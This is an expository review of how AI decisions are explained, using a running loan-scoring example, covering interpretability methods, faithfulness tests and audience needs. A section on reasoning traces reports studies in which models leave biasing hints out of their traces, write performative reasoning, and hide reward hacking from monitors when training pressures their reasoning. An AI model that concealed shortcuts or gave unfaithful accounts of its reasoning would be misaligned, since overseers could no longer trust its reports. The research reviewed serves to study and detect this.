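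log p(E | x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | E) + log [ p(x | E) / Π p(xᵢ | E) ] + log prior(E) + constant

Wojtowicz and DeDeo call the first part descriptiveness, which measures how well the explanation predicts each fact separately. They call the second part co-explanation, which measures how much better the explanation predicts the facts together than one would expect from its separate predictions. Simplicity belongs in the prior, because people can judge it before seeing any facts. The constant is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

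For example, the auditor may suspect that the bank penalises certain postcodes, but not know which. She looks at two neighbours with borderline applications, both of whom the bank refused. Without a postcode rule, each had a 50% chance of refusal, independently of the other, so the chance of two refusals was 25%. With a postcode rule, each still had a 50% chance, because the auditor doesn't know whether their postcode is on the list. But their results would usually match, with a 40% chance of two refusals, a 40% chance of two approvals and a 20% chance of one of each. Because having no postcode rule is simpler, she starts by considering it twice as likely. In logarithms to base 2, the calculation is:

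| Part | Postcode rule | No postcode rule |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Co-explanation | log₂(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.7 | log₂(0.25 / 0.25) = 0.0 |
| Prior | log₂(1/3) = −1.6 | log₂(2/3) = −0.6 |
| Total | −2.9 | −2.6 |

The simpler explanation is still more likely, at odds of 5 to 4. If the auditor then finds that the bank approved two neighbours in another postcode, the odds shift by another factor of 1.6, and the postcode rule becomes slightly more likely than the simpler explanation. Her preference for simplicity has a fixed weight, so enough evidence can outweigh it.

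Unification and precision also fit into this scheme. Unification is the expected co-explanation if the explanation is true. For the postcode rule it is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28, since 80% of pairs would match. Without the rule it is zero. Precision is the average logarithm of the probability that an explanation gives to the facts, again assuming the explanation is true. It is −1.72 with the postcode rule and −2 without it, so the rule makes more definite predictions.

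Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the scheme to describe how people reason badly. For example, a conspiracy theorist may give too much weight to co-explanation and too little to simplicity, and so find a large web of hidden connections convincing because it links so many facts.

The scheme shows where simplicity enters the calculation, but not how much it should count. The auditor chose her odds of two to one herself, and with even odds she would have favoured the postcode rule from the start. Bayesian Occam's razor, an argument Lombrozo describes, may provide part of the answer. A flexible explanation spreads its probability over many possibilities, so each one gets less. If one person says only that the bank's threshold is a whole number from 1 to 10, 6 gets a tenth of the probability. If another says the threshold is 6, that number gets all of it, and the second explanation gains ten times as much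 if 6 turns out to be right. But the argument favours specific explanations, which need not have few causes.

Philosophers also disagree about whether Bayes' rule captures everything that makes an explanation good. Some propose giving the best explanation extra weight. In simulations that Lombrozo cites, such a rule could beat Bayes' rule at being mostly right in the short term, although Bayes' rule minimises average inaccuracy in the long run.

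### Satisfying explanations that explain little

People can also find an explanation satisfying for reasons unrelated to its quality. Lombrozo describes experiments in which adding mostly irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings made non-experts worse at telling good explanations from bad ones, mainly because the bad ones seemed less bad. Explanations also seemed better when they were longer, and a scientific abstract seemed better when it included irrelevant mathematics. She suggests that people are following reasonable rules of thumb, since technical language often signals expertise and longer explanations usually contain more information.

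People also overestimate how much they understand. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write step by step how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying, an effect the paper calls the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was much smaller for knowledge of facts or procedures, perhaps because people can more easily tell whether they know a capital city or a recipe. An applicant who has read a list of attributions may feel she understands the bank's system until someone asks her to predict its next decision.

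People sometimes accept an explanation that has no content. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask people at a photocopier to let her go first with five pages. Without a reason, 60% agreed. When she added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. When she added "because I have to make copies", which is an empty reason because everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, 93% agreed. With twenty pages, 24% agreed without a reason, 24% with the empty reason and 42% with the real one. People apparently paid attention to the reason only when the favour was large enough to matter.

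In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a prototype app that recommended food. In this small study of 30 people, the empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to those from real ones. A bank could give an empty explanation by writing, "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria." The sentence has the form of an explanation, but it has almost no precision because it would be true of every applicant the bank refuses.

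### A framework for explaining a network's inner workings

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain neural networks by working out what their internal parts do. They can't rely on how satisfying an explanation feels. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published explanations of how a network performs a particular mathematical task. Both seemed valid, but they proposed incompatible mechanisms.

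Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory virtues more narrowly than most philosophers do, as properties that reliably indicate truth. They contrast these with explanatory values, the properties that researchers value in explanations. Ideally the two would be the same, but researchers can come to value properties that have little to do with truth.

Their list of virtues combines the parts of the Bayesian calculation with others from the philosophy of science. An explanation should be consistent, make predictions that could turn out false, succeed on new data and appeal to general laws where possible. It should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would improve its balance of accuracy against complexity. "The bank dislikes risky applicants" is easy to vary, because one can redefine "risky" to fit each decision. They consider simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary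 the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

They then assess four methods, whose main weaknesses differ:

| Method | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Group similar inputs or internal states, and let a typical member stand for each group | It doesn't identify causes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Break the network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once | Researchers can keep adding features without clear justification |
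| Circuit analysis | Find the parts that perform a task, and test them by intervening | It treats tasks separately and yields few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Use an explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level | Nobody knows how to scale it to much larger networks |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs the most promising because the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. An accurate explanation gives a guarantee close to the network's real performance, and a simple one takes less computation to check. Running the network on every possible input would also prove its accuracy. This gives an exact figure and requires no insight into how the network works, but it takes an enormous amount of computation.

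They discuss a similar extreme case, the "straightforward explanation", which is the complete record of a network's calculation for a given input, like the one the bank showed Lucie. They judge it accurate, precise, causal and testable, but not a good explanation, because it is far too complex and doesn't connect one input with another. That verdict is reasonable but fits poorly with their definition of a virtue. The record is true, so its complexity can't be a sign that it is false. Simplicity must be valuable here for another reason, presumably that people can use a simple explanation.

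### Whether simplicity tracks truth in a trained network

Simplicity could still help researchers choose between explanations when they don't yet know which one is true. The auditor's situation is a small test of this. She has seen the bank refuse the original applicant, who had missed a payment, and approve the neighbour and the average applicant, who had not. "The bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment" fits all three decisions and is simpler than the formula, but one more case refutes it. The colleague with one missed payment and four years in the job scores 7, so the bank approves him.

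This invented case shows that the auditor needn't rely on simplicity if she can submit test applications, though one case can't show how often simplicity misleads. Researchers with access to a network needn't rely on it either, because they can run the network on as many inputs as their computing resources allow. For them, simplicity is a sensible guide to which explanation to test first.

The usual statistical argument for simplicity is also weaker for explanations of neural networks. As Lombrozo explains, a complex hypothesis can fit accidental features of the data and then fail on new cases. Much of that risk comes from noise in the data, but a network's scores contain almost no noise, because the same input normally produces the same result. A complicated explanation based on a handful of inputs can still fail on others, but researchers can reduce that risk by testing more inputs.

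Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a better reason, based on how networks learn. They argue that a network that performs well on new data must have learned regularities in the world and stored them compactly, so a good explanation should uncover something compact. They cite evidence that language models reuse components called induction heads for many tasks. Where a network has reused a part like this, the simpler explanation is also the true one. But training mostly rewards correct outputs, however the network produces them, so other parts of the same network may have no short description.

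The little direct evidence on whether simpler explanations are more accurate is mixed. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, work on compact proofs has found that explanations closer to a network's real mechanism give both tighter guarantees and shorter proofs. In circuit analysis, however, accuracy and simplicity can conflict. Researchers want a circuit to behave like the network, include every part that contributes and leave out every part that isn't needed, but they can't always have all three. For example, the smallest circuit that performs a task may omit backup parts that would take over if others failed.

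The answer also depends on how researchers measure simplicity. If they count the entities in an explanation, "the tenth layer" counts as one, however many weights it contains. They could instead measure the length of the explanation, or of the shortest computer program that would generate it. For sparse autoencoders, earlier work counted how many features were active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length instead avoided several problems, such as needlessly splitting one feature into many. One explanation can therefore be simpler than another by one measure but more complex by a different one, and researchers have not agreed on which measure, if any, best indicates what a network is doing.

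## Faithfulness: whether an explanation must be true of the system

A simple and satisfying explanation can still be false. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the system's output. Researchers also call this correctness or fidelity. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. Most applicants would believe this explanation, because lenders often care how long someone has held a job.

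An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. LIME showed that a classifier recognised posts about atheism by the word "Posting", and this finding was useful because it sounded absurd. A developer who kept only plausible explanations would have discarded it.

A faithful explanation is accurate about the system, but not necessarily about the world. If a model has learned a spurious pattern, a faithful explanation of it describes a bad way to do the task.

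An explanation can match a system's outputs without describing how the system produced them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a rule based on race could reproduce many of the predictions, although the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. According to Rudin, COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

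### Deleting features and watching the output

Researchers usually can't look inside a network and read off what its output depended on, so they test explanations indirectly. The most common kind of test deletes features:

1. Rank the input features by the importance that the explanation gives them.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as the average, and run the system again.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and so on down the list, recording the output each time.
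4. Repeat with another explanation's ranking. The ranking that changes the output faster counts as more faithful.

The loan formula shows how much the test's result depends on the neutral value. SHAP ranks the applicant's missed payment first, while gradient × input ranks her income first. Her score is 5, and the table gives her new score after the test replaces only the top feature.

| Neutral value | SHAP: replace missed payment | Gradient × input: replace income |
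|---|---|---|
| Average applicant's value | 8 (a change of 3) | 7 (a change of 2) |
| Zero | 8 (a change of 3) | −1 (a change of 6) |

Both SHAP and gradient × input describe the formula correctly, but which one scores better on the test depends on the neutral value. SHAP scores better if that value is the average, and gradient × input scores better if it is zero, because these are the reference points the two methods use to calculate their attributions.

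Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list further problems in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. The results can differ between predicted classes, and different versions of the test can give conflicting results. The tests also measure more than correctness, since an explanation can score better by being more compact or more complete.

Deletion can also create inputs unlike any in the system's training data. Few real applicants have a job and no income, and a network trained on real applicants may respond oddly to such a person. Some researchers therefore delete the features from the training data and retrain the model before measuring how much worse it performs. That avoids the unfamiliar inputs, but the retrained model may use other features, so this is no longer a test of the original model.

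Another difficulty arises when either of two features would have been enough by itself to produce the same decision. The applicant with an income of £5,000, three missed payments and four years in the job scores −4. Replacing her income with the average raises her score to 3, and replacing her missed payments instead raises it to 5, but the bank refuses her either way. If a test recorded only the decision, neither feature would appear to matter by itself.

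### Comparing with a known answer

The other family of tests compares the explanation with an answer the researchers already know. The researchers build artificial data in which they choose the feature that determines the correct label, train a model until it is highly accurate, and measure how much the explanation overlaps with that feature.

For example, researchers might plant a pattern in 30 consecutive points of a graph with 200 points. An explanation highlights 30 points, 21 of them inside the pattern. Its precision, the share of highlighted points that are in the pattern, is 21/30, or 70%. Its recall, the share of the pattern that it highlights, is also 70%. But intersection over union, another common measure, divides the 21 shared points by the 39 points in either region, which gives 54%. A correctness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

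This kind of test assumes that the model relies on the planted feature, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee. For example, an auditor might create artificial applicants and label everyone with a missed payment as a refusal. If everyone with a missed payment, and nobody else, happens to have spent less than three years in their job, a network trained on this data could ignore missed payments, use only years in the job, and still get every label right.

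The two kinds of test would then give conflicting results. An explanation that cites missed payments matches the auditor's planted answer but fails the deletion test, because replacing the missed payments leaves the network's output unchanged. An explanation that cites years in the job fails the comparison but passes the deletion test. Here the deletion test is right. With the loan formula, though, it gave different results for two correct attributions, and the problem could be detected only by knowing the formula. Passing both kinds of test supports an explanation better than passing either alone, but does not prove it.

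### Rudin's case against approximations

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions where they can avoid it. Her argument has these steps:

1. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the opaque model's behaviour.
2. If the simpler model were completely faithful, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. So "explanations must be wrong" somewhere.
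3. If an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. People who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the opaque model either.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, a model simple enough to understand would be about as accurate.
5. Developers should therefore build the simple model and use it to make the decisions.

Rudin's definition of an explanation fits LIME, but not every form of explanation. "With £5,000 more income, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the bank's formula without reproducing it. Rudin has a different objection to explanations like this, which is that they can be correct but leave out too much to be useful. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other for the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.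 The maps look almost the same because they show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is also a little too strong. A simple model might match a network on every input without anyone having proved it. Afroogh and colleagues say, more carefully, that the simpler model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This weaker claim is enough for Rudin's purposes, since an applicant can't rely on an explanation that nobody has been able to check.

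Rudin's conclusion that occasional errors justify general distrust follows only if the errors could be anywhere. If the bank told the loan applicant that the linear approximation fails at three years in the job, she could trust it elsewhere. A 90% agreement rate can also make an explanation look better than it is. The rule based on race, for example, could match almost all of a model's predictions while always being wrong about the reasons for them.

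Rudin's case for interpretable models depends in practice mainly on the claim that they can be as accurate as more complex ones. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based only on age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results helped the team find faults in the data and improve the predictions by much more than that.

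Her examples mostly involve data that fits in a table with meaningful columns, such as loan applications. She accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can make them partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does. For these models, people must choose between an imperfect explanation, no explanation, and not using the model.

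### Idealisation in science and in explanations of AI

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Fleisher (2022) replies to what he calls the rationalization objection, that methods like LIME give mere rationalizations because their simple models work quite differently from the original model and sometimes make different predictions. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that they prevent understanding.

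He compares these methods to idealised models in science, which misrepresent the things they describe. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that take up no space. Philosophers who study understanding widely agree that people can learn a great deal from such models. If LIME's linear model works in the same way, it can help people understand a network even if it lacks perfect fidelity and doesn't perform similar calculations.

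Philosophers disagree about what the false parts of an idealised model contribute. Some hold that they only make the model more convenient, and that all the understanding comes from the true parts. On this view, the linear approximation of the loan system helps the applicant because it is right about what an extra £1,000 of income would do, and its false predictions about people who have been in their jobs longer add nothing to that understanding. An approximation could still give understanding, but only if it were faithful about what its recipient wanted to know.

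Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also argues that being partly false does not disqualify an explanation. She points out that scientists have not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth and often introduce distortions intentionally. She aims to separate such idealisations from deceptive explanations. A physicist who ignores the size of molecules has decided that it makes little difference to the question at hand, and knows that it matters at high pressure. A sparsity penalty, however, can remove years in the job from an explanation without anyone deciding that it makes little difference to the applicant.

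In earlier work that Fleisher describes, Sullivan identified a source of opacity called link uncertainty, which arises when people don't know how a model's components connect to the features of the world that it tracks. No explanation of the model alone can remove this uncertainty. The bank's formula, for example, is completely open, but nobody can learn from it whether people who miss a payment are less likely to repay a loan. Fleisher adds that learning the links might not make a network easy to understand, because the features it tracks may be too complex for people to recognise.

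These positions call for different evidence. Rudin would have to reconsider if someone found a high-stakes task on which the best interpretable model clearly did worse than an opaque one, despite serious efforts to improve it. She allows that such tasks may exist but wrote in 2018 that she had never encountered one. If Fleisher is right, people who receive a good approximation will understand the system better, which experiments can test. Neither kind of evidence would remove Sullivan's link uncertainty, because that requires repayment records showing that the features the bank's system uses predict who repays.

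### How correct an explanation has to be

Researchers often test whether people understand a system by having them predict its output on new inputs, a method called forward simulation. Someone who has read an explanation of the loan refusal might be asked to predict what the bank would decide about a colleague with one missed payment and four years in the job. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities. Prediction is one of these, so a person can do well at forward simulation and still lack others, such as the ability to describe the rule.

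Earlier experiments left it unclear whether more faithful explanations help people predict better. Baer and colleagues describe one by Colin and colleagues, who tested several saliency methods on images and found no clear link between a method's correctness score and how well people predicted. On some image sets, people did worse with the more correct explanations. But the methods also differed in how complex their maps looked, and people can often recognise a picture without any explanation.

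Baer and colleagues removed these complications by inventing both the data and the AI. They recruited 200 people online and showed them graphs of a wandering line with 200 points. Each graph contained either a peak or a valley 30 points wide, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. The simulated AI labelled graphs with the peak "Class A" and graphs with the valley "Class B". A coloured heatmap marked the part of the graph that supposedly determined the label, but people had to work out the rule themselves.

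The researchers varied correctness by sliding the heatmap sideways. In the fully correct version, it covered the whole planted feature. In the others, it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature and spilled onto an uninformative part of the line. The heatmap's general appearance stayed the same. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on average.

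| Correctness of heatmap | People | Average accuracy in test | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The best estimate was a loss of 6.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. They suggest that explanations stop helping below some threshold between 70% and 100% correctness.

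With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the test predictions right, while many of the others stayed close to chance. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

Some people predicted well but could not state the rule. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 described the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. They may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI, or they may have struggled to put an abstract shape into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas and not the line underneath.

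People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to what they had understood. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, although hardly anyone in those two groups could name the rule. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and then weakly to moderately. An applicant given a bad explanation of her refusal may therefore not notice that anything is wrong with it.

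The results support Rudin's worry that moderately unfaithful explanations can be useless. They also show that faithfulness isn't enough for understanding, which matters for her proposal too, since people can misunderstand an interpretable model. They count less against Fleisher, because a good idealisation is chosen to keep the important part clear, and the sideways shift in the heatmap drew attention away from it. A better test of his view would compare faithful but complicated explanations with simplified ones that keep the main factors.

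The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a 70% correct heatmap misled people or gave them no usable information. And the threshold can't be applied directly to scores from deletion tests, because correctness here meant overlap with a planted feature.

### Early tests of reasoning traces

Since a reasoning trace can help to produce the answer, researchers can test whether it did. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that carries the influence of the prompt to the answer. If the model gets from the prompt to the answer without using the trace, the trace may still look plausible and even match the answer. According to *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a trace to be procedurally sound, causally relevant and complete, and find that current methods often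 fail on all three counts.

Researchers had found both shortcuts and omissions by 2023. Turpin and colleagues put biasing hints into prompts, which changed the models' answers, but the models' traces didn't mention the hints. In a hypothetical case, a prompt about a loan application says that a senior colleague expects a refusal. The model recommends refusing the loan, but its trace mentions only the applicant's income.

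In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether the trace affected the answer at all. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four of their tests, which one can apply to the model that calculated a triangle's perimeter as 5 + 12 + 13 = 30:

- **Early answering:** ask for the answer without the reasoning. If it is still 30, the model may not have needed the trace.
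- **Adding mistakes:** change the third side from 13 to 14. A model that relies on the trace should now answer 31.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword the steps without changing their meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- **Filler:** replace the steps with meaningless text. If the answer survives, the content of the steps was unnecessary.

Lanham and colleagues found evidence that traces may be unfaithful, especially in larger models, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports.

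Most of these are deletion tests applied to text. Turpin's tests are more like a comparison with a known answer, because the researchers planted the hint and saw that it changed the output. The two approaches can give different results for the same trace. A model might need every line of its arithmetic to reach an answer, and so pass Lanham's tests, even though the trace omits the hint that led to that method.

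The results of inserting mistakes can also be hard to interpret. A model that detects the wrong side length and disregards it will still answer 30, so it will seem not to have used the trace even if it did. In 2025 Arcuschin and colleagues found that models do silently correct errors in their reasoning, so the written steps don't describe how the model got from the error to the right answer.

### Reasoning models since 2025

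Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and there is some evidence that this makes their traces more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training. However, the study used only one type of hint, an opinion from the user, and one multiple-choice test.

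Emmons and colleagues reported in 2025 that traces also tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to perform well. This makes sense if unfaithfulness comes from shortcuts, because a model can't take a shortcut on a problem it can't solve in one step. A reader then has more reason to rely on the trace of a long calculation than on the trace of an easy question, though the model may not need every part of the trace.

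*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine openly available models to estimate when they settled on their answers to seven reasoning benchmarks, and compared this with when the answers appeared in the traces. The two often didn't match. Most commonly, the model had already settled on an answer but kept writing as though it were still working it out. A trace could improve accuracy without showing when the model had formed its answer. The method may miss some of the ways a model stores an answer, and the largest model tested had only 32 billion weights.

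Asking a model about its reasoning afterwards doesn't solve the problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that the reasoning in models' traces affected their outputs, but the models did not acknowledge this when asked. A rationale written after the answer can therefore be unfaithful even when the reasoning trace was faithful.

Some researchers separate faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily someone can use a trace to monitor a model. *Lie to Me* reports earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their traces left out key factors. For example, an auditor checking whether a model considered an applicant's postcode can't tell from a trace that doesn't mention the postcode, even if the trace is accurate about everything else.

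Training can also improve faithfulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that penalises a model if its answer stays the same when researchers alter its rationale, which pushes it to rely on what it has written. Another method trains models to write traces whose important steps affect the answer, and it also improved results on school mathematics problems. The paper adds that a trace must be valid as well as faithful. If a model miscalculates the third side of a triangle as 14 and therefore gives the wrong answer, 31, its trace may be faithful but invalid, and the reader can use it to find the mistake.

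### Training that hides shortcuts

Other kinds of training make traces less faithful. In 2025 Baker and colleagues showed that models trained while their reasoning was monitored could write harmless-looking traces and still behave harmfully. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

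Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning traces would have thought its behaviour was improving.

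Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change in the first run. The first run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Developers who find a shortcut in a trace may therefore do better to discourage it without putting pressure on the reasoning, for example by checking the solution itself.

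## Audience: who is asking and what they need

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. The weights 2, −3 and 1 tell an engineer at the bank how sensitive the score is to each input, but an applicant may only want to know whether to check her credit record for mistakes. Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that whether a reason explains anything depends on who is asking and why. Their example is the question "Why is that car red?" In a physics lesson, a good answer mentions the wavelengths of light that the car reflects. If the car belongs to a friend who usually prefers other colours, a better answer is that the dealer had only red ones.

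On one account, a reason counts as a practical explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. By that standard, "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" doesn't explain a loan refusal. Like telling a child "because I said so", it gives a reason but no insight into how the decision came about.

If the quality of an explanation depends on its purpose, it isn't just a matter of taste, because researchers can test whether the explanation serves that purpose. For example, they can test whether an explanation helps applicants find errors in their records, although the result wouldn't show whether the same explanation helps an auditor.

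### Fitting an explanation to a mental model

Martens and colleagues define a good AI explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to understand it and predict what it will do.

Suppose a loan applicant believes that banks look only at income. If the bank tells her that £5,000 more income would have got her the loan, the explanation is true and fits what she believes. But she still thinks only income matters, so she can't understand why the bank approved her neighbour, who earns the same. The bank could instead tell her that her missed payment lowered her score by as much as an extra £15,000 of income would have raised it. This explanation starts from something she already knows, that income matters, and adds that her payment history matters too.

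Fit should therefore mean that an explanation connects with what a person believes and corrects it where it is wrong. Agreement alone isn't enough. Martens and colleagues warn that people may follow bad AI advice because its explanation doesn't conflict with their own mental model. Forward simulation can test for fit by checking whether the person's predictions improve.

### Four groups and their questions

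The literature on explainable AI usually sorts people by their role, or stakeholder group. The categories vary, but most of them fit into four groups, which would need different explanations of the same loan refusal:

| Group | Question | Ability the explanation should give | Fitting explanation of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Does the system work as intended? | Find faults and fix them | "Changing one missed payment to none raises the score from 5 to 8, so a single wrong entry can reverse a decision." |
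| Users who act on outputs, such as loan officers | Should I accept this refusal? | Recognise when to overrule the system | "She scored 5 and needed 6. One missed payment cost 3 points. The formula doesn't consider why she missed it." |
| People subject to decisions | Why did you refuse me, and what can I do about it? | Correct errors, contest the decision or improve a later application | "Your record shows one missed payment. Without it, we would have approved the loan. Another year in your job would also have been enough." |
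| Auditors and regulators | Does the bank follow the law and its own rules? | Check the system across many cases | The formula, the threshold and all past decisions, with this refusal worked out as 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 |

The loan officer's explanation mentions what the formula leaves out because the officer can look into those facts himself. If he learns that the applicant was in hospital when the payment was due, he may have good reason to overrule the refusal.

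The applicant may also want a justification. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that descriptions of how a system works are not enough for people with a right to challenge its decisions. To argue that the rule is unfair, the applicant would need to know why the bank subtracts three points for a missed payment, and she can't learn that from the formula.

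### Differences within a group

A person's role is a poor guide to what they know. A data scientist applying for a loan has the same role as an applicant with no technical training. Martens and colleagues note that a simplified account may be enough for some people affected by a decision, while others want a detailed and technically rigorous one.

People in the same role can also have different goals. One refused applicant may want to correct her record, another may want to reapply next year, and a third may suspect that the bank discriminates. The third needs to know whether her postcode affected the score, but the explanation in the table doesn't include that.

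One refinement is to describe people by what they know and want to find out, whatever their role. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) does this and matches each explanation method to the questions it can answer. The drawback is that a bank, for example, knows who its applicants are but usually not what they want to find out, and the simplest way to learn that is to let them ask.

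### Explanation as a conversation

Miller's finding that explanation is social implies that an explanation can take several turns. The explainer guesses what the other person doesn't understand, and that person's next question shows whether the guess was right. A letter from the bank doesn't let the applicant ask a follow-up question.

Xuan and colleagues describe two systems that answer follow-up questions. TalkToModel translates a user's question into an analysis of the model, and InterroLang does something similar for language models. The applicant might ask such a system, "What if I had been in my job for a year longer?" The system would recalculate her score and show her that 6 points would have been enough.

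Xuan and colleagues built a conversational system to explain a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. A language model identified what the user wanted to know and chose an explanation method. An ordinary program then ran that method on the network, so the language model couldn't make up the numbers in the explanation.

### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

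Before testing whether conversation helped, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. They showed each person three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time: a SHAP feature attribution, a counterfactual, and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how one person's score would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. They asked four questions about each explanation, although no single explanation contained the answers to all four.

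People generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they usually failed to notice and worked one out from their own assumptions. Four of the nine people used the attributions to decide which way a feature should change. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values were too low and should increase. By that logic, the loan applicant should miss more payments, because her missed payment contributed −3.

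Seven people assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones. The loan applicant would make this mistake if she heard that one more year in her job would have been enough and concluded that her short time there had hurt her most, when the missed payment had lost her more points.

All nine tried to rank the features by the shape or steepness of their ICE curves. For the loan formula, the steepness of each curve is the feature's weight, so ranking by steepness can give a different order from SHAP.

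Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, after a term from software engineering. An explanation hides the details of how a method works, but people need some of those details to know what they can conclude from the explanation.

Giving people more explanations didn't reliably help. When the researchers put all three explanations on one screen, people tended to stick with their favourite and either treat the others as confirmation or ignore them. The conversational system gave people the right explanation for their question but didn't tell them why the first explanation couldn't answer it. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that a counterfactual lists the important features.

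The researchers then built the Explanation Navigator, which first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the system explains why and shows one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, each of whom saw either attributions or ICE curves. Participants with a chat system had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants.

Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chat. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of correct answers. For attributions, the figures for unanswerable questions can be calculated from the other two columns.

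| What people had beforehand | Attributions: all questions | Attributions: answerable | Attributions: unanswerable | ICE curves: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a short note | 49.3% | 67.6% | 37% | 40.1% |
| Chat that pointed out the explanation's limits | 61.5% | 79.2% | 50% | 49.2% |
| Chat that also showed a suitable explanation | 76.0% | 80.4% | 73% | 72.0% |

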